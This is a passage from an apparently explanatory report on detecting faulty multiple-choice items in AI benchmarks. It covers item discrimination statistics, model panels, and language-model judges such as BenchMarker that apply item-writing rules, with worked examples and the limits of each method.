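Gema and colleagues compared ten leading models' original scores with their scores on only the questions without errors. In virology, the original scores ranged from 55% to 60%, and the new scores from 86% to 93%. Llama 3.1 405B rose from 16th place to joint first.

That jump is less dramatic than it sounds, partly because the original ranking included many more models. Among the ten alone, Llama had been eighth. Only 43 virology questions were sound. The four models tied for first got 40 right, the three tied for fifth got 39, and the last-place model got 37, so one lucky answer could move a model four places. The original scores also appear to cover all 166 of MMLU's virology questions, so some of the change may come from the different set of questions. The result is good evidence that the original virology ranking was unreliable, but it doesn't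 show that the new order is right.

In law and formal logic, models did about as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones, or better. Gema and colleagues suggest that the models may have memorised the answers, since a model shouldn't be able to match a faulty key by reasoning. But more than half of the faulty questions in both subjects had several correct answers, and a model can match the key on such a question without having seen it. A model that chose evenly between two correct answers would match the key only about 50% of the time, so higher accuracy could reflect preferences that match the key as well as memory. With 18 faulty questions in law and 13 in logic, the results could also be due to luck.

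### Item discrimination

Experts needed to read all 5,700 questions to find these faults. Models' answers can show a reviewer where to look first. *Item discrimination* measures how strongly success on one item goes with success on the rest of the test. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) calculates it across models as

discrimination = correlation between the score on the item and the total score on all other items

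The item score is 1 if the model matches the key and 0 if it doesn't, and the result lies between −1 and 1. *Learning More from Less* (2026) uses a simpler version that compares the top and bottom 27% of models:

discrimination = share of the top group matching the key − share of the bottom group matching the key

The table gives six imaginary models' answers to three items, each with A marked as the correct answer. B is as good as A in the tied item and is the right answer in the wrongly keyed item. Answers in bold earn the point. Because there are so few models, the last row compares the top two with the bottom two.

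| Model's score on the other items | Sound item | Tied item | Wrongly keyed item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | **A** | **A** | B |
| 90 | **A** | B | B |
| 80 | **A** | B | B |
| 70 | **A** | **A** | **A** |
| 55 | C | **A** | C |
| 40 | D | C | **A** |
| Correlation | 0.89 | 0.09 | −0.61 |
| Top two minus bottom two | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |

On the sound item, knowledge helps a model choose the keyed answer. On the tied item, it only helps the model rule out C and D, and the model then has to guess which of the remaining options is keyed. On the wrongly keyed item, a model that knows the correct answer loses the point, while a model that makes the same mistake as the writer earns it.

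In general, ties have low discrimination and wrong keys have negative discrimination. If the top group always picks an option that is actually correct and the bottom group guesses among four options, the simpler formula gives 0.75 for a sound item (100% − 25%), 0.25 for a two-way tie (50% − 25%) and −0.25 for a wrong key (0% − 25%). An item with an ambiguous distractor can also have negative discrimination if only the best models apply the exception that makes the distractor correct, as in the warm-blooded tuna example.

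Answer patterns can mislead when strong models share a preference. If a question has two equally good options, it looks sound when all the strong models choose the one marked correct, and wrongly keyed when they all choose the other. Subjective questions can also go unnoticed when strong models share the writer's taste.

Discrimination varies widely between items in real benchmarks. Among 567 MMLU items that 66 models answered, *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* gives an example with a discrimination of 0.84 and others near zero or below. MMLU-Pro had a smaller share of low values, but some of its items discriminated poorly despite expert review. Low discrimination doesn't always mean an item is flawed, because very easy items can't separate models either.

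### How "Fantastic Bugs" found faulty questions

*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, from a team at Stanford, starts from the common practice of summarising a model's ability by its average score. If the average really contains all the useful information about ability, the chance of a correct answer must follow what is known as the Rasch model:

P(correct) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

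For every item, this chance rises with ability. Models that do well on one item should therefore tend to do well on any other, and an item that breaks the pattern deserves a closer look. The team measured this in three ways:

- *Item-total correlation* compares success on the item with the model's total score, much like item discrimination.
- *Tetrachoric correlation* compares two items at a time. It treats a right answer as a sign that the model has passed some threshold on a continuous scale, and estimates how closely the two underlying scales are related. The team averaged the result over all pairs that include the item.
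- *Item scalability* adds up how far success on the item varies together with success on each other item, and compares the sum with what chance would produce.

The assumption is strong. If a benchmark tests several unrelated skills, a sound item may correlate weakly or even negatively with the rest because it tests a skill that few other items require.

The team applied the method to nine benchmarks, including medical questions, Thai exams, school maths and several parts of MMLU, using answers from 40 to 91 models for each. They ranked the items by tetrachoric correlation. Reviewers with relevant backgrounds, such as two licensed medical professionals and a native Thai speaker, then checked the 50 most suspicious items in each benchmark. In the benchmark where the method worked best, 42 of the 50 items (84%) were faulty.

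The 84% is the highest of the nine benchmarks' results, although Stanford HAI's *Squashing 'Fantastic Bugs'* (2025) presents it as the result across all nine. It also doesn't account for the faults that the method missed. On GSM8K, where earlier reviewers had marked 88 of 997 questions as invalid, none of the three statistics flagged all 88, and each flagged a different set.

Several of the flagged items have the faults this report describes. One asks for the factors of 36 − 9x². The key is 9(2 − x)(2 + x), but (6 − 3x)(6 + 3x) and a third option are also correct. If the question asked for the expression to be "factored completely", only the key would be correct. In MMLU's clinical questions, reviewers found rankings such as "second most common" that didn't specify a place or year.

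A Thai question describes a doctor hurrying to an emergency patient when the national anthem begins and people are expected to stand still. The keyed answer is to run by a route where nobody will see. The paper considers it morally better to ignore the anthem and run straight to the patient, and attributes the keyed answer to the exam provider's emphasis on outward conformity. The question asks only what "you" would do, without stating the standard that determines the correct answer.

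### The language-model reviewer

The Stanford team also tested a language model, OpenAI's o1, as a first reviewer. They gave it a question, the answer key and several models' answers, and prompted it to label the question valid or invalid. If the question was invalid, o1 also had to name the type of fault and explain it briefly, so that a person could check the explanation instead of reviewing the question from scratch.

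The team reports that o1 identified invalid questions among the first 100 GSM8K questions with 98% precision. About 30 of the 100 were invalid, so a single false positive would have lowered precision to about 97%. The 98% may instead be the share of all 100 questions that o1 classified correctly.

The test is weak evidence about multiple-choice items because about 28 of the 30 invalid questions had grading issues (correct answers rejected for their format), which are rare in multiple-choice tests. Only one was ambiguous. The Stanford AI Lab describes the first review as particularly efficient at detecting grading issues.

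### A pilot with a panel of models

Stanford HAI reports that benchmark makers have had mixed reactions to the work, because many are reluctant to commit to continuous improvement. They could avoid some later corrections by running the same analysis before release. A team would give its draft questions to a panel of models, calculate each question's discrimination, and send the lowest-scoring ones to reviewers along with the options the strongest models chose.

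Unlike the panels that screen for difficulty, this panel needs weak models as well as strong ones, because discrimination depends on the difference between their results. If there are only a few dozen draft questions, a model's total score on the other drafts will be a poor guide to its ability, so the team can instead rank the models by their scores on an established test of the same subject.

A small panel of models produces many false alarms. If a sound question's true correlation is 0.4, its measured correlation will be negative about a fifth of the time with 7 models, but almost never with 70, assuming the models answer independently. The Stanford team recommends using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations.

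Land and Bikel's method flags items on which stronger models do worse. They tested it with panels of different numbers of models on seven benchmarks, most of which ask a model to choose the best of two or more responses. With all 114 models, 98% of the 100 most suspicious items had wrong answer keys. The figure was 97% with 57 models, 90% with 29, 85% with 15 and 71% with 7. A language model, GPT-5.4, judged whether the keys were wrong, so these figures may be too high if it makes the same mistakes as the panel.

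Even the full panel missed many faults. By GPT-5.4's verdicts, 81% of the 874 flagged items had a wrong key or no single best answer, compared with 3% of the rest. But there were more than 18,000 unflagged items, so roughly 550 of them were faulty, and the flags caught only a little over half of all faulty items. Items with no single best answer tended to rank lower on the list than wrong keys, as the calculation for ties predicts. The method is therefore better at finding wrong keys than at finding equivalent options, which reviewers also tend to miss.

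Models can also agree on a wrong answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that missed a question on a Colombian law test picked the same distractor 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Agreement among models on a distractor is therefore a poor reason to change the key without an expert's check. Models with similar training also add less information than the same number of independent models would.

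Discrimination can be misleading for the hardest items too. Suppose that only the best of 70 models can solve a sound item. If the other 17 models in the top group all choose a tempting distractor while the bottom group guesses, the item's discrimination is 1/18 − 25%, or about −0.19, close to the −0.25 that a wrong key would produce. Land and Bikel's method flagged six items from GPQA Diamond, on which weak models seemed to guess while strong ones converged on a distractor. They counted all six as false alarms because they assumed that Diamond's keys were correct. At least one should be rechecked, because it asks for the "most common" sources of hard-to-spot errors in genomics but gives no data on how common each one is.

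If every model fails an item, the statistics can't show whether the answer key is wrong or the question is very hard. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark with 820 items, keeps such items because they may distinguish future models. Automatically deleting every item with low discrimination would remove them, so an expert should work through each one before deciding whether to keep it.

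## Language-model judges that look for writing flaws

To use a language model as a judge, researchers give it a written rule and an item and ask whether the item breaks the rule. The model usually explains its answer, whereas item statistics give a reviewer only a number. Item statistics also require answers from dozens of models, but a judge can check a single draft, so a writer could get a reply within minutes of finishing one.

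### The 19 rules

Several of these judges apply 19 rules that Marie Tarrant and colleagues used in 2006 to study flaws in nursing exams. The rules are a shortened version of guidelines that Haladyna, Downing and Rodriguez published in 2002. Some prevent clues to the answer. For example, every option must fit the stem grammatically, and the key must not repeat words from the stem. Others concern layout, such as the rules to put numerical options in ascending order and leave out "all of the above". Three rules are most relevant to subjective superlatives, equivalent options and ambiguous distractors. The examples come from the BenchMarker paper by Balepur and colleagues.

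| Rule | What it requires | An item that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Single best answer | One best option, with no equally correct alternative | A question about where to get something woollen that nobody can wear offers both a fabric store and a clothing factory |
| Clear language | Wording with only one meaning | "What lasts only as long as the antibodies survive in body fluids?" |
| No vague terms | Options without unquantified words such as "often" | An option says that a frozen water balloon contains "a whole bunch" of something |

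No rule in the rubric specifically covers subjective superlatives. The rule about vague terms applies to the options, so "Which of these metals is best for making a saucepan?" doesn't break it. A judge could flag the question for having no single best answer, but a judge that would answer "copper" may not. Balepur and colleagues chose this rubric partly because it leaves out subjective rules, such as "avoid trivial material". It also leaves out the older advice to avoid items based on opinions.

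By convention, an item is unacceptable if it breaks two or more rules. An item therefore passes if its only flaw is having two correct answers, but an answerable item fails if it has a blank in the stem and its numbers are out of order.

### The first detectors

*Assessing the Quality of Multiple-Choice Questions Using GPT-4 and Rule-Based Methods* (Moore, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) tested two ways of automating the rubric on 200 questions that college students had written in chemistry, biochemistry, statistics and collaboration courses. One method was a program with a separate test for each rule, such as comparing the lengths of the options. The other asked GPT-4 about one rule at a time. Two experienced question writers labelled the same questions by hand.

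The program matched 91% of the human labels and GPT-4 matched 79%. But the experts found only 323 flaws in 3,800 checks (200 items × 19 rules), so a program that never reported a flaw would have matched 91.5%. GPT-4 also reported an average of 4.2 flaws per question, compared with the experts' 1.6.

Both methods did badly on questions with more than one correct answer. The experts found only four, all in the collaboration course. The published scores imply that the program caught three of the four and raised 44 false alarms, while GPT-4 caught two and raised 55. The program also relied on GPT-4 to check for this flaw, by having it answer the question. Moore and colleagues suggest that confusing wording sometimes led GPT-4 to the wrong answer. Some of the false alarms may also have been real flaws that the experts missed.

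Moore, Costello and colleagues (2024), in *An Automatic Question Usability Evaluation Toolkit*, combined the two methods in a tool called SAQUET. It checks eight rules, including the one on vague terms, by matching fixed text patterns, and five more with older language-analysis software. For the remaining six, including the rule on multiple correct answers, it adds a check by GPT-4. The team had also tried GPT-4 on unclear wording but found it too critical.

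SAQUET matched 94.1% of the human labels on 271 questions. Moore and Diana (2026), in *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items*, a review of 14 studies, calculate that never reporting a flaw would have matched 93.1%. The first author of the review helped create SAQUET, so this is partly self-criticism. A more informative measure when flaws are rare is the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × flaws correctly flagged ÷ (number of items flagged + number of items with the flaw)

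F1 is 1 if a detector flags every flawed item and nothing else, and 0 if it flags none of them. SAQUET's F1 ranged from 0.91 to 1 across the subjects tested for "none of the above", from 0 to 0.58 for unclear wording, and from 0 to 0.46 for multiple correct answers. The last range is very imprecise because only 12 of the 271 questions had more than one correct answer, but it is far below the range for "none of the above".

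### How BenchMarker judges an item

BenchMarker uses a separate language-model prompt for each of the 19 rules. Each prompt contains the rule, some guidelines, an instruction to pass borderline items, three items that follow the rule and three that break it. The judge returns a pass or fail, a confidence score from 1 to 10 and a short explanation. BenchMarker's other checks look for questions that are already online or that can be answered from the options alone.

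Balepur and colleagues tried 23 models as judges and chose the best one for each rule. GPT-5 checks whether the wording is clear, and Gemini 2.5 Flash checks for vague terms and whether there is a single best answer. Running every rule costs about 2 cents per item with Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, or 10 to 15 cents with the more accurate Gemini 2.5 Pro. A team could check 1,000 draft items for $20 to $150, which is much cheaper than paying experts to read them.

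### How often the judges were right

To test the judges, the team collected 3,419 human labels, each for whether one benchmark item broke one rule. A random sample would have included few of the rarer flaws, so they mixed items that GPT-5 had flagged with items it had passed. They also used 4,123 existing labels on university-level exam questions.

Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on the benchmark items, with a kappa of 0.53. It agreed with the human labels 82% of the time, while a judge that never reported a flaw would have agreed 74% of the time. Its published scores imply that about two-thirds of its flags were correct and that it found about two-thirds of the flaws.

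On the exam questions, the judge's kappa was only 0.33, and about three in ten of its flags were correct. In both sets, it reported a breach in roughly one of every eight checks where the humans found none. But the humans found breaches in only 7% or 8% of the checks on exam questions, compared with 26% on benchmark items, so false alarms made up a larger share of its flags on the exam questions. A team with careful writers should expect the same, because a flag is less likely to be correct when flaws are rarer. SAQUET reached a kappa of 0.48 on the exam questions, but its developers had tuned it on them.

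Some rules are much harder to judge than others. Balepur and colleagues give rule-by-rule results for Command R, the model they recommend to teams that can't use commercial ones. Its kappa was 0.94 for "none of the above" but 0.35 for clear language, 0.26 for a single best answer and 0.22 for vague terms. Stronger models probably do better on all of these, but comparing two options still requires subject knowledge that detecting the words "none of the above" does not.

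Confidence scores may help a team decide which verdicts to trust. Command R's overall kappa rose from 0.37 to 0.67 when counting only the 31% of verdicts it gave a confidence of 10 out of 10. Llama 3.1 70B's kappa, however, rose only from 0.22 to 0.26, so a team should test a judge's confidence scores on labelled items before relying on them.

The human labels have limits too. One computer-science researcher labelled all the benchmark items for writing flaws, and a second labelled 50 items per rule as a check, agreeing with the first at least 85% of the time on every rule. This agreement supports the grammar labels, but the items include graduate-level questions in many subjects, and two computer scientists can't always tell whether a second option in a law or chemistry question is also correct. If a judge flagged a real flaw that the labeller missed, the test would count the flag as a mistake.

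### Twelve benchmarks by who wrote them

The team then ran BenchMarker on up to 1,000 questions from each of twelve benchmarks. The table groups the results by who wrote the questions.

| Writers | Benchmarks | Average share of rules broken | Questions breaking two or more rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam writers | SAT, ARC, AQuA, MMLU | 5–12% | 25–64% |
| Experts with a model | SuperGPQA | 18% | 77% |
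| Crowdworkers | CommonsenseQA, Social IQa, PIQA, QASC, OpenBookQA | 21–27% | 90–97% |
| Researchers | TruthfulQA | 28% | 97% |
| A language model (wrong options only) | HellaSwag | 42% | 100% |

The last column looks alarming partly because a judge checking 19 rules has many chances to make a mistake. If every question were flawless and the judges wrongly reported a breach in 5% of checks, with each error independent of the others, about 25% of the questions would still get two or more flags (1 − 0.95¹⁹ − 19 × 0.05 × 0.95¹⁸ ≈ 0.25). The figures for SAT are also 5% and 25%, so its results can't show that any of its questions are flawed. The rates for crowdsourced questions are too high to explain this way unless the judges make far more mistakes on them.

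The results for the three most relevant rules come from the paper's appendix.

| Rule | Exam questions that break it | Other questions that break it | Highest rate in one benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single best answer | 7.8% | 29.5% | QASC, 59% |
| Clear language | 6.4% | 53.6% | HellaSwag, 99% |
| No vague terms | 6.9% | 19.5% | HellaSwag, 62% |

SuperGPQA's total number of flaws was comparatively low, but the judge found no single best answer for 39% of its questions. Only QASC and CommonsenseQA had higher rates. QASC has eight options per question and SuperGPQA usually has about ten, so each question has many distractors that might also be correct.

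The 39% may be far too high, though. The same judge found no single best answer in 10% of MMLU questions, but the experts who created MMLU-Redux estimated that only 3.5% had several correct answers, no correct answer or a wrong key. Even if the judge caught all of these, the experts would have accepted about two-thirds of the questions it flagged.

Different judges can also report different flaw rates. The share of HellaSwag items found to have several correct answers was more than twice as high in BenchMarker as in Chizhov and colleagues' study, and the difference could come from the models, their instructions or both. A judge's rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the team also reports which model and prompt it used.

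The most common flaws have little to do with second correct answers. Outside the exams, 61% of questions didn't fully state the problem in the stem, 56% had implausible distractors, and about half had unclear wording or an unfocused stem. Exam questions most often had unnecessary information (36%), followed by an unfocused stem (25%).

Many of the flaws these judges flag are deliberate features of the format. HellaSwag's stems are unfinished passages, so it isn't surprising that 96% of them don't state a problem. Medical cases often include normal findings because a physician has to work out which facts matter. Balepur and colleagues acknowledge that some rules don't suit every benchmark. Moore and Diana recommend recording an item's format and audience before judging it, and letting the judge answer "not applicable" or "uncertain".

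### Do flagged questions lower scores?

Balepur and colleagues also tested ten models on the questions. Average accuracy was 75% on questions with two or more writing flaws and 83% on the rest. In all eleven benchmarks that contained both kinds of question, models did better on those with fewer flaws, by 3 to 18 percentage points, so the difference wasn't just due to harder benchmarks having more flaws.

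They then removed the questions with two or more flaws, which left about 17% of the total. For comparison, they averaged the results of 100 random samples of the same size. The table shows the accuracy of the top four models, with their ranks in brackets.

| Model | All questions | Flawed questions removed | Random samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.8% (1) | 95.8% (2) | 91.6% (1) |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 87.4% (2) | 93.7% (4) | 90.8% (3) |
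| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.5% (3) | 96.1% (1) | 90.9% (2) |
| GPT-5 Mini | 85.8% (4) | 95.3% (3) | 89.9% (4) |

Two models moved by two places compared with the full set. But models also scored higher on the random samples than on the full set, probably because those samples matched the smaller set's mix of benchmarks, which included more of the easier ones. Compared with the random samples, no model moved by more than one place. In the team's statistical tests, the change was still larger than random removal would produce. Gemini leads GPT-5 by only a handful of questions, so the change at the top is the least certain.

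None of this shows that bad writing caused the wrong answers. Questions about complicated subjects may be harder, and they may also need long stems and options, which contain more places for a judge to flag. Removing such questions would raise scores even if they were all sound. The best test would be to fix only the flaw in a question and then give both versions to the same models.

Another of the team's analyses suggests that most flagged questions still work. The team estimated how well each question separates strong models from weak ones, and questions with two or more flaws averaged 1.27, compared with 1.33 for the others. (According to the table's caption, flawed questions score higher, but its figures show the opposite.) The gap should be much larger if most flagged questions had two equally good options or a wrong key, so its small size suggests that many flags concern style. However,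 ten models are too few for a precise estimate.

Evidence from students is also mixed. Moore and Diana describe a study of 7,126 science and mathematics questions from an online learning platform. Automated flags for writing flaws explained about 22% of the variation in difficulty overall but only 3% in mathematics. Questions flagged for having several correct answers separated strong from weak students less well, as expected. But they were also easier than other questions, although having several correct answers should make a question harder when only one is accepted. Many of the flagged questions may therefore not have had several correct answers.

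### Repairs that add new flaws

Running the same judges on the old and new versions of a benchmark can show what a repair changed. MMLU-Pro's additional distractors lowered average accuracy from 79% to 63%, as intended. But the share of questions in which BenchMarker detected a correct distractor rose from 10% to 22%, and the share with implausible distractors from 7% to 17%. The "zero" and "does not change" item is one of the resulting flawed questions.

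Each new distractor may be no more likely to be correct than the old ones. MMLU-Pro increased the number of options from four to as many as ten, so a question can have nine distractors instead of three. If three distractors give a 10% chance that at least one is correct, nine of the same quality give about 27% (1 − 0.9³). The observed 22% is slightly lower. Writing better distractors or adding fewer of them would help.

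GoldenSwag removed most of the HellaSwag items with several correct answers, and the share of items with options of noticeably different lengths fell from 52% to 43%. The average share of rules broken still rose from 42% to 44%, because grammatical mismatches became more common. For measuring what a model knows, the repair was probably worthwhile despite the higher average, since items with several correct answers matter more than bad grammar.

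Balepur and colleagues also asked three models to repair TruthfulQA questions, and gave them a list of the flaws BenchMarker had found in each one.

| Model | Two or more flaws before | Two or more flaws after | No flaws after | At least one new flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 64% | 26% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet | 97% | 64% | 32% | 68% |
| Qwen 235B | 97% | 68% | 26% | 62% |

The same judges found the original flaws and graded the repairs, and no people confirmed the results. Some of the "new" flaws may be false alarms, and some repairs may have passed the judge's check without improving the question. The table is still a good reason to recheck every repaired item from scratch, as was necessary for the heart-rate item.

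In smaller studies, people have checked revised questions for something the rubric doesn't cover. In one that Moore and Diana review, GPT-4o revised 20 economics questions using fixed rules. Experts rated 17 of the new versions flawless, but only 14 still tested what the original question was meant to test. In another, ten outside reviewers found no significant overall difference between 36 health questions and their revised versions, while four of the study's authors preferred the revisions.

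### Newer judges

The studies from 2026 show the same gap between easy and hard rules. According to Moore and Diana, two language models agreed closely with experts on which of 85 medical questions had negatively worded stems, but only weakly on whether questions matched the learning objectives. In a dental study, experts found 44 flaws in 43 questions, and GPT-4 detected 12 of the flaws. It caught all seven duplicate questions, three of eight flawed distractors and one of six incorrect or missing answers. GPT-4 is an old model, so today's models might do considerably better.

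A pharmacology team had language models answer test questions and sent a question for review if two models gave the same answer and it differed from the key. Judging by the published rates, this caught 6 of 17 flawed questions and wrongly flagged 5 of 70 sound ones. The method takes little effort and finds a few bad questions, but it misses any flawed question on which a model chooses the key. A judge that evaluates each option could catch some of those.

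Other recent tools check benchmarks for AI agents, which carry out tasks such as fixing software. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) ran an automated auditor on 168 benchmarks and found serious problems in more than 25.7% of the tasks. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used language models to compare a task's instructions with its scoring program and other files. The makers of one scientific benchmark confirmed 12 of the problems this method found, and an audit of 50 biology tasks cost less than $15.

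These results are encouraging, but they don't carry over directly to multiple-choice questions. An auditor can often show that a scoring program rejects a valid solution by pointing to a contradiction between the program and the instructions. A multiple-choice item contains only the stem, the options and the key. If a judge model treats a matter of opinion as fact, for example that copper is the best metal for saucepans, nothing in the item will reveal the mistake.

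### Judges with the same blind spots

A judge can miss a flaw for the same reason the question's writer did. If it hasn't learned that bluefin tuna keep their muscles warm, it will pass the item about warm-blooded animals, where tuna is a distractor and dolphin is the keyed answer. A tested model with the same gap will choose dolphin and get the point, so its score won't reveal the flaw either. Only a model or person with more knowledge of fish will catch it.

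The judge's preferences may also affect which questions are kept. In BenchMarker, Gemini models judged 12 of the 19 rules, and Gemini 2.5 Pro alone judged seven. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also one of the ten models tested, and it rose from third place to first after the flagged questions were removed. A model may be less likely to flag questions that it can easily understand, and keeping those questions would favour it when it takes the test. But most of the rules that Gemini 2.5 Pro judged concern form, such as the order and length of the options, and GPT-5 Mini also moved up although it judged none of the rules, so the change may well be a coincidence. Repeating the analysis with judges from companies whose models aren't in the ranking would show whether it is.

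Using several judges helps only if their mistakes differ. When Balepur and colleagues combined three open-weight judges, the best combination had a kappa of 0.39, and Command R alone had 0.38. This fits the earlier finding that models often agree on wrong answers. A person who knows the subject is more likely than another language model to catch what the first judge missed.

### Using a judge before release

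Software or a language-model judge can enforce formal rules with little supervision. Checking for "none of the above", duplicate options or unsorted numbers takes little judgement, and a writer can dismiss a mistaken flag in a few seconds. The benchmark's builder should first turn off rules that don't suit it, such as a ban on unfinished stems in a sentence-completion test.

When checking for second correct answers, a judge should be used only to choose which items a person reads first. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 draft items have this flaw, and that a judge finds two-thirds of them and wrongly flags one sound item in eight. Reviewers then read the 152 flagged items, 33 of which are flawed, instead of all 1,000. The 848 unread items include 17 flawed ones, a rate of 2%, compared with 5% of all the drafts. The judge's assumed detection and false-alarm rates are averages across all the rules,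 so it may do worse on this one.

The judge should name the rival option and the reading or circumstance that makes it correct. A reviewer can check "the saxophone has a reed" in a minute, but if the judge only answers "fail", the reviewer has to find the flaw without help. The builder may also want to reverse BenchMarker's instruction to pass borderline items. That instruction reduces false alarms in a published audit, but before release an unnecessary second look usually does less harm than a flawed question.

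Subjective superlatives need their own prompt. It could ask the judge to state the standard that ranks the options, and then say whether informed people might reasonably use another standard and choose differently. For the saucepan question, a capable model should list heat conduction, weight and price. The builder would first have to test the prompt on questions such as the saucepan and walking-stick items, because a judge that is good at imagining other standards may also find one that favours an implausible option such as the lead pipe.

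People still have to decide whether an unusual reading is reasonable and whether a repaired question tests what the writer intended. A specialist should approve any change to the answer key. Reviewers should also read a random sample of the items the judge passed, because the flagged items can't show how many flaws it missed. If a sample of 200 contains no flaws, the flaw rate among all passed items is probably below 1.5%.
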